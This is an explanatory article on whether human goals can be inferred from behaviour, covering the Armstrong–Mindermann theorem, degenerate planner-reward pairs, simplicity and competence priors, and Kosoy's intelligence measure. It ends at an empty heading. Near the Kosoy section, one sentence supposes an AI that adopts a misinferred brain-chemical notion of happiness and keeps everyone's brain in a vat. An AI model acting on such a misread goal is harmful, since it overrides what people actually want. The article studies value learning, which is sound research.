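# Can limits on the planner or shared human priors make goals identifiable? Replies to the no-free-lunch theorem for value learning

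## Why behaviour alone does not reveal goals

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns numerical scores to situations and actions, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that starts with an agent's behaviour and tries to infer the reward function, as a way of working out what the agent wants. It particularly interests researchers who want AI systems to act on human goals, because people find their goals hard to write down but constantly provide evidence of them through their behaviour.

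Inferring goals from behaviour requires an assumption about how goals produce behaviour. The simplest is that the agent does whatever serves its goals best, and much of the early work assumed this. But people forget, procrastinate and misjudge odds in systematic ways, so an algorithm that assumes good choices will treat their habitual mistakes as evidence of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that a learner cannot infer both the mistakes and the goals from any amount of behaviour unless someone adds an assumption about how the agent turns goals into actions. Replies to their theorem add different assumptions. Some limit the kinds of decision-making that the learner may consider, some require the decision-making to resemble human cognition, and some rely on expectations that people already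 share about one another.

### Policies, rewards and planners

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had earlier posed a simplified version of the difficulty, which he called the easy goal inference problem. A machine has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano thought even this problem was far from solved, and he traced the trouble to the part of the model that describes mistakes. A perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate that person. To do better than the person, the machine needs to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and it can predict the behaviour accurately without knowing this.

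Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same situation mathematically. Their environment has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for moving from one state to the next. A policy π assigns an action to every state, including states that never come up. A reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of state and action. The planner p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's rationality and biases, so a flawless reasoner and a procrastinator have different planners. A planner and a reward function form a compatible pair when p(R) = π, where π is the observed policy.

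The setting favours the observer, who knows the environment and the whole policy and can therefore predict every action. Observing more behaviour cannot help the observer choose between the pairs of planner and reward function that fit this policy.

Theorem 1 of the paper shows that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The second half of the theorem is that if a planner can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only those planners that cannot produce π.

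Inferring a reward function statistically also requires assumptions about the planner. The probability of a policy given a reward function is a sum over planners: P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p). This sum cannot be calculated without a prior P(p) over planners, and no amount of observed behaviour supplies that prior. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) similarly notes that any particular behaviour could be explained by a term in the reward function or by a bias in the planning algorithm.

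The planner in the proof is odd, but more ordinary interpretations of behaviour also conflict. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes an agent with a complete and very short program. It presses one button until somebody flips a switch, then presses a second button, and changes buttons again at each further flip. Three different accounts of the agent predict every press. It may want to press the first button and have its will overridden by the switch, as coercive brain surgery might do, or it may want to press the second and be freed from a constraint by the switch. It may also be fully rational throughout, with the switch changing what it enjoys.

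### Three degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann build three compatible pairs mechanically from the policy. Any proposed restriction has to deal with these degenerate pairs.

One planner-reward pair that produces the agent's policy π combines the indifferent planner, which returns π for every reward function, with the zero reward function, which scores everything at 0. On this reading, the agent behaves as it does without having any goals.

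Another pair combines the greedy planner, which in each state takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with the reward function R_π, which gives 1 for the action π prescribes and 0 for any other. The greedy planner then selects the action π prescribes in every state. Under this interpretation, the agent never makes a mistake, because its only goal is to act as it does.

The remaining pair reverses both the planner and the reward function. The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function −R_π gives −1 for following π and 0 for departing from it. The action that π prescribes always has the lowest reward, so the policy is the same, even though the agent gets −1 at every step when it could have had 0.

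### Exercise or television

A small example shows how these planners affect an ordinary judgement. A person has one free hour each evening, can exercise or watch television, and always watches television. Let R(T) and R(E) be the rewards of television and exercise, and let d = R(T) − R(E), the amount by which the person prefers television. Rewards run from −1 to 1, so d can be anything from −2 to 2, and a negative d means the person would rather exercise. Leaving exact ties aside, the policy is compatible with the following:

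| Planner | Action it returns | Rewards that fit "always television" |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | the one with the higher reward | d > 0: the person prefers television |
| Minimiser | the one with the lower reward | d < 0: the person prefers exercise |
| Indifferent | television, whatever the reward | every d |
| Lazy | the one with the higher reward, after a bonus of b for television | d > −b: television, or exercise by less than b |

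Every row of the table fits the record of evenings equally well, so a thousand more evenings of television would not favour one row over another. Most acquaintances would choose the lazy planner. They would guess that the person somewhat wants to exercise but is too lazy to do it, and they may well be right.

### The negation test

For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R): reverse the sign of every reward, then plan as p would. The negative of a maximiser is a minimiser. Apply the negative planner to the negated reward function and the two signs cancel:

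(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

If a planner p and a reward function R are compatible with a policy, −p and −R are too. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP (2020), asked in conversation how anyone could tell a person who acts perfectly on one set of preferences from a person who acts perfectly badly on the opposite set.

A quick test for any proposed restriction is therefore whether it allows the planner −p whenever it allows p. Call the planners that an inference method may consider its planner class. The feasible set is then the set of reward functions that at least one planner in the class maps to the observed policy π. Suppose the class contains −p whenever it contains p. If R is in the feasible set, then p(R) = π for some p in the class. The class also contains −p, and (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so −R is in the feasible set too. An inference method that uses such a class therefore cannot rule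 out that the person wants the exact opposite of what they seem to want.

The problem remains even when the planner is psychologically believable, as the lazy planner is. Let d be the reward for television minus the reward for exercise. With a bonus of 0.5 for television, the lazy planner alone rules out any d below −0.5, which would be a preference for exercise stronger than half a point. Its negative chooses the action with the lower reward, again with a bonus for television, and fits any d below 0.5. If the class includes both planners, every value of d fits the behaviour.

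A useful restriction must break this symmetry, either by excluding the negatives of the planners it keeps or by restricting the reward functions directly, for example by ruling out any that score severe pain above comfort. The same requirement applies if we assign probabilities to planners instead of excluding some. If a prior gives (p, R) and (−p, −R) the same probability for every pair, then R and −R remain equally probable however much behaviour we observe.

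Breaking the symmetry is necessary but not sufficient to identify the reward. A class of planners containing only the maximiser and the indifferent planner breaks it, because the class has no minimiser. Every reward is still feasible, though, because the indifferent planner is compatible with all of them.

### What a wrong guess can cost

An observer who cannot identify the reward function might still hope to choose a policy that does tolerably well under all the candidates. The standard measure of failure is regret, which is the value of the best policy minus the value of the chosen policy, both measured by the true reward function.

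In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a lower bound on regret for a related problem, in which an agent observes its rewards through a channel that may distort them in any way. They showed that any policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could suffer. The proof uses the same kind of reversal as the negation test. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so each true reward function R can be paired with 1 − R, with the distortions chosen so that the agent observes the same thing in both cases. The agent therefore behaves identically in both, and any reward it gains under R is lost under 1 − R. The larger of its two regrets must be at least their average, which is half the gap between the best and worst possible totals.

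Armstrong and Mindermann carry the bound over to value learning by treating the human policy as a distorted signal of the human reward function. For any policy π that a machine might follow on a person's behalf,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

Suppose a digital assistant books the person's evenings. One candidate reward function gives television 1 and exercise −1, and the other reverses them. If the assistant books television every night, the regret per evening is 0 under one candidate and 2, the maximum, under the other. If it tosses a coin, the expected regret is 1 under either candidate, half of the maximum, and no schedule can guarantee less. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reaches the same figure in a similar small example, where the true reward may favour either of two states. No policy does better than alternating between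 them, which loses half of the attainable value.

This is a worst-case bound. The disastrous reward function may be wildly improbable, and most people would say that it is, but observing the policy alone gives no grounds for saying so.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

No-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learner succeeds in every possible world, are common in machine learning but rarely worry anyone in practice. Most of the worlds in which a sensible learner fails are extremely complicated, so the usual response is to have the learner favour simple hypotheses and set those worlds aside. Armstrong and Mindermann devote most of their paper to arguing that favouring simplicity does not eliminate the indifferent planner and its relatives, though one would expect it to.

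Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, where an object's complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. A program that outputs a compatible pair needs only a few more instructions to output the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. A few instructions are also enough to turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. The indifferent planner just returns π, and R_π checks whether an action is the one π prescribes. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as any compatible pair can be.

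How close the degenerate pairs come in complexity to the simplest compatible pair depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if converting a compatible pair into a degenerate one, or into its negation, never lengthens the shortest program by more than c. In such a language, all three degenerate pairs are within c of the simplest compatible pair in complexity (Proposition 7), because each can be obtained by converting that pair. Similarly, (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ in complexity by at most c (Proposition 8), because each is the negation of the other.

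These results depend on the description language being "reasonable". Someone could design a language in which the sensible account of a human being has the one-character name "0" and every other planner-reward pair needs an enormous program, and simplicity would then pick out the right answer. There is no settled criterion for which languages are reasonable. But that language has the answer built into it, and in ordinary programming languages the greedy planner is short to write, needing only a loop and a comparison.

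Armstrong and Mindermann's Conjecture 9 is that the sensible pair, the one that matches human judgement about what the person wants and where they go wrong, is more complex than the degenerate ones. Neither proposition shows this, and the arguments for it are qualitative. A sensible pair has to record human bias in detail. In experiments on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and seemed to do so more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would need the sizes of such effects. Even if these sizes are already implicit in the policy, Armstrong and Mindermann argue, separating bias from preference takes further choices that the policy leaves open, and people make those choices differently. American and Indian subjects gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Subjects who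 faced the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds on hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann add that centuries of work on rationality have produced no simple recipe.

Critics dispute the conjecture, and some hope that counting a program's running time as well as its length would change the result. If the conjecture is false and the sensible pair also has close to the minimum complexity, a preference for simplicity would be roughly neutral between it and the degenerate pairs, instead of counting against it. Proposition 8 holds either way, and we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person who likes television from one who hates it.

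### Ambiguities that more data can reduce

Specialists in inverse reinforcement learning knew long before 2017 that behaviour underdetermines reward, but the ambiguities they had identified are milder than the one in the no-free-lunch theorem. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) classifies these earlier ambiguities for an agent that the observer knows to be optimal.

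Some of the ambiguity lies only in how the reward function is written down. Multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change the best course of action in any environment. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states express the same preferences. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and regard it as superficial. A constant reward function also belongs in this category. It makes every policy optimal, so no experiment can rule it out. Some subtler changes to the reward also leave behaviour unchanged in a given environment, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes these for agents that choose with some noise.

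Amin and Singh's other category, experimental unidentifiability, arises because behaviour in one environment may not distinguish between two substantively different reward functions. If we know only that an optimal person picks television over exercise, we cannot tell how they rank reading. But we can offer them a choice between reading and exercise, or between reading and a gamble that yields television with some probability and exercise otherwise. We can then vary the probability to find where reading falls on the scale. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can freely choose the environments needs only a small number of them to recover the reward function up to rescaling.

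Their method works because it fixes the planner in advance. Suppose the person is instead a minimiser whose rewards are the negatives of those the experimenter attributes to them. In every experiment, gambles included, that person chooses as a maximiser of the attributed rewards would, so the experimenter gets a precise estimate with the wrong sign. More environments only reveal more of the policy, and Theorem 1 already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accordingly treats Armstrong and Mindermann's setting as a separate case, in which the learner must infer both the reward function and the model of behaviour from a single stream of data.

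### What an assumption changes

Once the planner is fixed or bounded, the feasible set of reward functions can be defined precisely. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) defines it for two cases. If the person acts optimally, the set contains the reward functions under which no policy earns more than the observed one. If the person falls short of the optimum by an amount known to lie between L and U, the set contains the reward functions under which the observed policy's shortfall is in that range.

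In the television example, the shortfall is zero when d is zero or more, and −d when d is negative. The same behaviour therefore fits different rewards depending on the shortfall we assume. If we assume the person acts optimally, d must be at least 0. If we allow a shortfall of up to 0.5, d can be as low as −0.5, so the person may mildly prefer exercise. Allowing a shortfall of up to 2 rules out no rewards. If we instead assume a shortfall between 0.5 and 1, d must lie between −1 and −0.5, which means that a person who has never exercised prefers exercise.

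Recent work makes such assumptions openly. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume an upper bound on how far each of several imperfect demonstrators falls short of optimal, and keep the reward functions that satisfy every bound. They prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges this set and work out when it strictly shrinks, though it always contains constant rewards. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still finding out what they like, and show that what an observer can recover depends on the kind of learner assumed. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average shortfall approaches zero over time, the best action is recoverable, but no method can guarantee recovering the sizes of the rewards. If the observer makes the stronger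 assumption that the learner's estimates approach the true rewards and its choices are Boltzmann-rational, the sizes are recoverable too, once the observer fixes what the rewards sum to. A Boltzmann-rational learner picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value times a rationality parameter.

Inferring goals from behaviour requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Observation alone cannot supply these beliefs about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe the theorem as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". People guess one another's wishes every day, and their guesses often agree, so by the theorem they must already share some normative assumptions.

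In a long exchange under Armstrong's post, he and a commenter disputed how many such assumptions are needed. The commenter observed that he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. The anti-rational reading implies that he wanted to be stabbed, and the indifferent reading implies that he did not care, so this one example rules out both. He thought a data set of such examples would rule out most of the harmful reward functions. The example works, but only because we already believe that people do not want to be stabbed, which the behaviour itself does not establish. Armstrong agreed that a few obvious constraints eliminate all the standard degenerate cases, but he worried that a vast number of other reward functions, many of them simpler than the sensible one, would satisfy the same constraints. They never settled the dispute, and it is hard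 to see how they could have without writing out the constraints in full. Each proposed restriction should be assessed by what it removes from the feasible set.

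## Excluding implausible planners by simplicity, running time or competence

The degenerate pairs look contrived, but a preference for short explanations does not exclude them when it is applied to the planner-reward pair as a whole. One could also try to exclude them by assuming that real minds have limited time to compute, or that agents are usually fairly good at getting what they want. None of these assumptions requires knowledge of human beings. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann address several variants that readers had suggested to them.

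### Limiting the planner and the reward separately

If we cap only the complexity of the reward function, the indifferent planner with the zero reward remains possible, because no reward function is simpler than zero. If we cap only the planner's complexity, the greedy and anti-greedy planners remain possible, because each takes a few lines of code and the reward function contains all the detail of the behaviour.

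Each of these pairs puts nearly all its complexity into one component, so a natural response is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes all three. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that most proposals of this kind came from a wish to escape their theorem, not from a principled view of planners and rewards, and they answer with another construction. They divide the states into two groups by any simple rule, then use the indifferent planner and its zero reward in one group and the greedy planner and its matching reward in the other. The combined pair still produces the observed policy, and moving the dividing line shifts complexity between planner and reward.

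For the person who watches television every evening, the rule might separate weekdays from weekends. On weekdays, the person would have no preferences and watch television anyway. On weekends, they would want only to do whatever they actually do. This is an implausible account of a person, but it meets the requirement. Armstrong and Mindermann say there is no reason to expect a sensible pair to be simpler, though they do not prove that this pair is the simplest that meets the requirement.

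Limits of this kind also fail the negation test, because reversing a sign barely changes the complexity of either component. That small change could matter only for pairs right at a limit.

### Counting running time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, which makes it an odd measure for explaining a finite mind. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who has criticised the argument from simplicity, gives the extreme example of a universe with simple laws whose inhabitants simulate our world and write down a person's policy in flaming letters. A program that runs this universe until the letters appear and then reads them out could be a very short program for the person's behaviour, but it would be absurdly slow. He suggests that a measure that penalises slow programs might do better.

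Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures. Let l be the length of a program, and let t be the time needed to run the planner's program on the reward's program. For each pair, take the programs that minimise

Kt = l(planner) + l(reward) + log t, or

KT = l(planner) + l(reward) + t.

The indifferent planner does well on both running time and simplicity. It doesn't use its reward function, so it runs about as fast as the policy itself, and the zero reward adds almost nothing to the description length.

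The greedy planner seems more vulnerable to a penalty on running time. To choose an action, it must look up the reward of every available action, and each lookup runs the policy again to check whether that action is the prescribed one. If there are a hundred actions and the policy takes a million steps to compute, the greedy pair takes a hundred million. This adds a penalty of 99 million under KT but only the logarithm of 100, or less than seven bits, under Kt, so only KT could plausibly exclude the greedy pair.

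Armstrong and Mindermann rescue it by also assuming that the planner can read the source code of its reward function. They then write a version of the greedy planner that first checks whether the code has the form "run this policy and return 1 if the action matches". If so, the planner runs the policy once and returns the resulting action. Otherwise, it searches through the actions as usual. This version always gives the same output as the greedy planner, but its running time falls to roughly that of the policy. The anti-greedy pair needs the same assumption.

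Proposition 10 states these results, but the paper only sketches the proof. A critic could reasonably reject the extra assumption, since it is strange to imagine a person inspecting the code of their own desires for shortcuts. But rejecting it rules out only two pairs, and does so decisively only under KT. The indifferent planner does not depend on the assumption and is compatible with every reward function.

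Considering running time does not help identify the sign of the reward either. The proposition does not cover negation, but a negative planner with a negated reward needs only a few extra operations each time it looks up a reward. This multiplies the running time by at most a small constant, so it adds at most a small constant to Kt.

### Could the sensible pair be the shortest?

Kokotajlo argued that Armstrong and Mindermann gave almost no reason to believe their Conjecture 9, that the sensible pair's complexity is well above the minimum.

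Suppose the shortest program for a person's behaviour works by storing the person's real goals and real way of making decisions, and applying one to the other. An indifferent planner would then have to contain that program plus a few more instructions, so it would be slightly longer than the sensible pair. A search through programs in order of length would find the sensible pair first. Kokotajlo calls this the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. He does not believe it, but he thinks the paper's arguments do not refute it. Human bias may be very complicated, he says, but so is human behaviour, and a complicated pair can still be the shortest way to produce it. The sensible pair contains information that the policy lacks, but so does every other way of generating the policy.

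He also thinks the argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe by dividing it into laws and initial conditions, much as we divide behaviour into a planner and a reward. In a degenerate division, the initial conditions could be an empty void, with laws that list everything that happens, or they could contain the whole history, with laws that do nothing. Both are nearly as short as the shortest division. If that were enough to defeat Occam's razor, we could not use it to find the laws of physics, and few philosophers of science would accept that.

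The division matters in physics for much the same reason as in value learning. Suppose we ask whether posting the nuclear launch codes on the internet would have led to a missile launch. To answer, we change the conditions, keep the laws and see what follows. If the laws merely list the actual history, changing the conditions has no effect on what follows, and we conclude that posting the codes would have been harmless.

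Armstrong replied that physicists want to predict what happens in actual and counterfactual situations, and with unlimited data and computing power they could do so completely. The equivalent for a human is to learn the policy. The theorem already assumes we know the policy, and we would still have to decide how to divide it into a planner and a reward function. Kokotajlo was unpersuaded, because physicists who knew every event would also still want a division to answer counterfactual questions. Another commenter gave what looks like a better reason to doubt the comparison. A law of physics takes one state of the world to the next, so a single history contains an enormous number of examples of the law. A planner takes a whole reward function to a whole policy, and we see only one policy and never the reward function that produced it. To learn the planner the way we learn a law, we would need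 to see what the same person would do with other goals.

Armstrong agreed that the named degenerate pairs are not much of a problem in themselves, since two bits of information would exclude them. But other pairs, almost as degenerate, would fit the new information, and excluding those would take more. He argued that by the time we had added enough, we would have written out the sensible pair by hand.

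His other reply is that the sensible pair also contains information about the person's mistakes. Under that pair, anchoring on irrelevant numbers is a bias, while paying more for better-tasting chocolate is a preference. The pair also implies how far the person falls short of their own goals in each situation. Under each degenerate pair, this shortfall is the same in every situation. Armstrong compares the pairs to compressed files. A degenerate pair is like a file that unpacks into a picture and a blank page. The sensible pair is like a file that unpacks into the same picture and a second, detailed one. This file has to be larger if the second picture is at least partly independent of the first.

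Kokotajlo answered that this begs the question. If the shortest program for the behaviour already contains the person's goals and way of deciding, the second picture is not independent of the first, and extracting it adds almost nothing to the program's length. Armstrong accepted that this could be so, but replied that the step from behaviour to biases would then have to be simple, and he took it as evidence against such a step that nobody has found one. That evidence is weak, because nobody has a complete human policy to work from. The paper proves Propositions 7 and 8, but Conjecture 9 and Kokotajlo's hypothesis are rival guesses about the length of a program that nobody can write.

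Kokotajlo gave a reason to doubt his own hypothesis. The simplest account of a brain may not divide into a planner and a reward. It may have many components, and people would have to argue about which of them an AI should serve and which it should improve upon.

Even if his hypothesis is true, the negated pair is only a few instructions longer. A learner that always picks the shortest pair would choose correctly. But if the negated pair were five bits longer, a learner that weights pairs by 2 to the power of minus their length would give it 1/32 of the sensible pair's probability. That is some protection, but not much when the alternative is the exact opposite of what the person wants. The odds also depend on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for finding a minimum but none for a maximum, the minimiser could easily be the shorter planner.

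Simplicity seems to help in some ordinary cases. Kokotajlo imagines someone who claims to care about the poor but gives little, gives conspicuously and chooses ineffective causes. We could say they want to help the poor and add a separate excuse for each lapse, or say they want to be seen to care. The second account is simpler, and many people would find it more plausible for that reason. But both accounts assume that the person broadly pursues their goals, so we are comparing goals while holding the planner more or less fixed.

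### Expecting agents to be good at what they want

If we expect agents to be reasonably competent, a minimiser becomes an unlikely explanation of their behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use this idea to ask whether a system has goals at all. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing by its mechanism and explaining it by its beliefs and desires. For example, the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is purely reactive. Its mechanism is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but the very short description "it wants to win at Go" predicts a good deal of what it does.

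Orseau and colleagues compare two families of explanation. A "device" maps inputs directly to outputs. An "agent" has a utility function u and is ε-greedy, meaning it takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and otherwise one of the remaining actions. "Best" takes future rewards into account, unlike in the degenerate greedy planner. The observer gives the two families equal prior probability, averages over the members of each and applies Bayes' rule. For a general theory, they propose giving each utility function a weight that halves with every extra bit in its description.

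They tested a small version on a simulated grid with coloured balloons. They considered only the four balloons as goals, weighted equally, and the devices reacted to the cell in front of them and their own last move. The figures below are negative natural logarithms of the probability of each path, so a lower figure means a better explanation.

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
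| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The method tolerates considerable incompetence, since it still identifies a goal when the path is nearly twice as long as necessary. But its result for the change of balloons depends on a special model that lets agents switch goals. Without that model, the agent score is 92.14 and the system looks like a device.

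The degenerate pairs reappear in the general version. A device is essentially the indifferent planner. The observer can also use a utility function that rewards a system for doing whatever it does, and its description is about as long as a description of the behaviour. Orseau and colleagues notice a related danger when they penalise devices for running time. If agents aren't penalised for the time they spend planning, everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest counting the length of an agent's utility function twice. On length alone, a goal then has to be less than half as long as the mechanism it replaces. This penalty is sensible, but the observer has to choose its size.

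The negation test gives a less comfortable result. Orseau and colleagues let ε take any value from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and an agent with ε close to 1 almost always avoids the best action. Suppose there are two actions, and a person makes T choices, of which k are best according to u. The probability of that record, averaged over ε, is

1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, k)],

where C(T, k) is the number of ways of choosing k items from T. Reversing the utility function turns k into T − k, and C(T, k) equals C(T, T − k), so the probability is unchanged. After ten evenings of television, a person who wants television and one who wants exercise both get a probability of 1/11.

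Offering more actions only partly helps. Suppose reading is added to the list, and the person's utility function assigns 1 to television and 0 to exercise and reading. The reversed function assigns 0 to television and 1 to the other two. Television is then the only action that is not best, so an agent with ε near 1 nearly always chooses it, and the two utility functions tie again. The tie breaks if the reversed function ranks only one action highest, because the agent's errors would then be spread over television and the other lower-ranked action. The balloon experiments could not reveal this problem because none of the four goals was the reverse of another.

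The obvious repair is to limit ε to at most one half, which assumes that a person choosing between two actions does no worse than chance. Ten evenings of television then favour the hypothesis that the person prefers television by 2,047 to 1, but only because of the limit. If the person would rather exercise but is too lazy to do it, they do worse than chance every evening, and the method assigns a very high probability to the wrong preference.

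The same symmetry appears in a later measure from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which scores a system by how much better we can predict it by assuming that it optimises a given utility function than by assuming that it acts at random. A mouse that goes to the cheese every time scores 0.69, and one that does so 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues think this reasonable, since they want to know whether the mouse's record with the cheese is an accident. They add that one could make the score negative for any system that does worse than random. Inferring which goal the mouse has would require that adjustment, and would also require assuming that agents do better than chance at achieving their goals.

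### Kosoy's measure of intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, builds the assumption of competence into the definition of intelligence. An agent is intelligent, relative to a goal, if few other policies would serve that goal as well. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, define the intelligence of a program G as

g = −log Pr[ L(π) ≤ L(G*) ].

Here G* is the policy that G carries out, and π is a policy drawn at random from a baseline distribution. L is the expected loss of a policy, given a prior over what the world is like. In the full definition, the loss can also depend on the program G. The probability is the chance that a random policy does at least as well as the agent. With base-2 logarithms, a probability of 1 in 1,024 makes g equal to 10 bits.

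Losses are bad, so doing at least as well means having a loss no greater than the agent's. If U is a utility function, the inequality turns round:

g = −log Pr[ U(π) ≥ U(G*) ].

One later exposition switched to utilities but kept the original inequality sign until a reader pointed out the mistake. The chance that U(π) ≤ U(G*) is the chance that a random policy π does at least as well as G* under −U, so the uncorrected formula gave each utility function U the score that belongs to −U.

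The corrected exposition also shows how to recover a utility function from an agent. The probability that the agent has utility function U is proportional to 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G*)], where K(U) is the length of the shortest description of U. This equals 2^(g − K(U)), where g = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G*)] is the agent's intelligence relative to U, measured in bits. A goal is therefore more probable if the agent pursues it more intelligently and if it takes fewer bits to describe.

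This formula passes the negation test. In the example of ten evenings of television, suppose all 1,024 possible schedules are equally likely in the baseline. Only one schedule contains as much television as the person's, so g is 10 for the goal of watching television. Every schedule contains at least as much exercise as the person's, so g is 0 for the goal of exercising. If the two goals take equally long to describe, television is 1,024 times as probable. But the formula breaks the tie by assuming that no one consistently fails at their goal, so, like the limit on ε, it misjudges a lazy person who wants to exercise but never does.

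The choice of baseline matters a great deal. Suppose a person wants to watch television but exercises by mistake every tenth evening, for a thousand evenings. Under the equal-weight baseline, the goal of watching as much television as possible scores about 535 bits, while a contrived goal that rewards only this exact schedule scores the full 1,000. The contrived goal is also short to describe, because the mistakes are regular, as systematic biases are, so it easily outranks the television goal.

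Kosoy and Appel suggest a baseline that favours simple policies, which removes the advantage. If the schedule is easy to describe, a random draw from this baseline is fairly likely to produce it, so the contrived goal gains roughly as many bits as it takes to describe. A sensible goal can do better, but only if serving it well is harder than describing it. Winning at Go meets this condition provided we count computing time as well as program length, since a short program can play perfectly by searching through all possible games. An earlier version of Kosoy's definition therefore penalises policies for computing time and memory as well as length, though she later argued that a version without these penalties also works.

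Kosoy offered this approach as an alternative to Armstrong's view that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences, and she conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined utility functions. She soon came to think that her formal statement of the conjecture was false, though a different version might hold. In the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda (2023)*, which describes the wider research programme, a reply similarly concedes that a conjecture about optimal policies and utility functions fails as stated, because the same policy remains optimal if the utility is set to zero after an action that the policy never takes.

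These conjectures concern optimal or highly intelligent agents, but the practical aim is to learn from people. Under Kosoy's proposed protocol, first called PreDCA and later Physicalist Superimitation, an AI would identify the people whose choices could have prevented its existence, infer their utility functions and act on a combination of them. She suspects that limited intelligence like that of humans makes the utility function somewhat ambiguous, and she hopes that an arbitrary or cautious choice among the candidates would be good enough. That depends on how much the candidates differ. One commenter compared happiness as measured by certain brain chemicals with happiness as people would understand it after much more thought. An average person's behaviour might serve both about equally well. If the chemical version is 20 bits shorter, the formula makes it about a million times as probable,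 and an AI that acted on it might keep everyone's brain in a vat.

### The wasp in the sugar trap

*Goal-directedness*, a post from a project on how to tell when behaviour has a goal, describes a wasp that smells sugar water, flies into a trap and drowns. It observes that, by the usual standards of accuracy and simplicity, "it wanted to be in the trap" is a better explanation than the obvious one, that the wasp wanted sugar. Similarly, if a weak chess player loses most games to a stronger one, and we expect the player to be good at what they are trying to do, we may conclude that they are trying to lose.

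Kosoy's formula gives the same result if we consider only the trap. If one random flight in a thousand ends in the trap, the wasp has about 10 bits of intelligence relative to the goal of being trapped. It has zero bits relative to the goal of bringing food back to the nest, because every flight does at least as well as one that brings nothing back.

Looking at the wasp's whole policy, including what it does in gardens without traps, helps. There it finds food and carries it home, which counts against the goal of being trapped. But the policy also includes the wasp's mistake, so a mixed goal of bringing food home unless there is a trap, and getting into the trap if there is one, fits all of its behavior. This goal takes longer to describe, but if the prior over environments gives traps enough weight, its better fit can outweigh the added complexity. It then scores higher than the goal we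 would attribute to the wasp, even though we know the whole policy.

*Goal-directedness* proposes to fix this by including the wasp's limitations in the explanation. The explanation is then that the wasp wants to bring nutritious food back to the nest but overestimates its chance of getting out of the trap. Similarly, the weak chess player wants to win but can look only a few moves ahead. These explanations are much better, and they separate having a goal from being good at reaching it.

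But once an explanation may include false beliefs, gaps in knowledge and faulty reasoning, we can again fit the behaviour by adjusting any of them. The post conjectures that we could fit any behaviour perfectly by complicating just one part of the explanation, whether the goal, the agent's picture of the world, its knowledge or its reasoning, while keeping the others as simple as possible. It regards this as more or less established for the goal and the reasoning, the latter by Armstrong's argument. We put the complication in the wasp's beliefs about traps because we know that wasps feed a nest and did not evolve among jars of sugar water. Nothing in its flight shows that the complication belongs there.

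## Assuming a known model of human decision-making

We know a good deal about how people make decisions, including how they go wrong. An observer can therefore write down a formula for how people turn goals into choices, treat it as known, and work backwards from the choices to the goals. Economists have estimated preferences this way for decades, and much of inverse reinforcement learning does the same. With this assumption, the planner class contains one planner, or a family of planners that differ only in a few numbers, and we can calculate exactly which reward functions remain feasible.

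### What variable choices reveal

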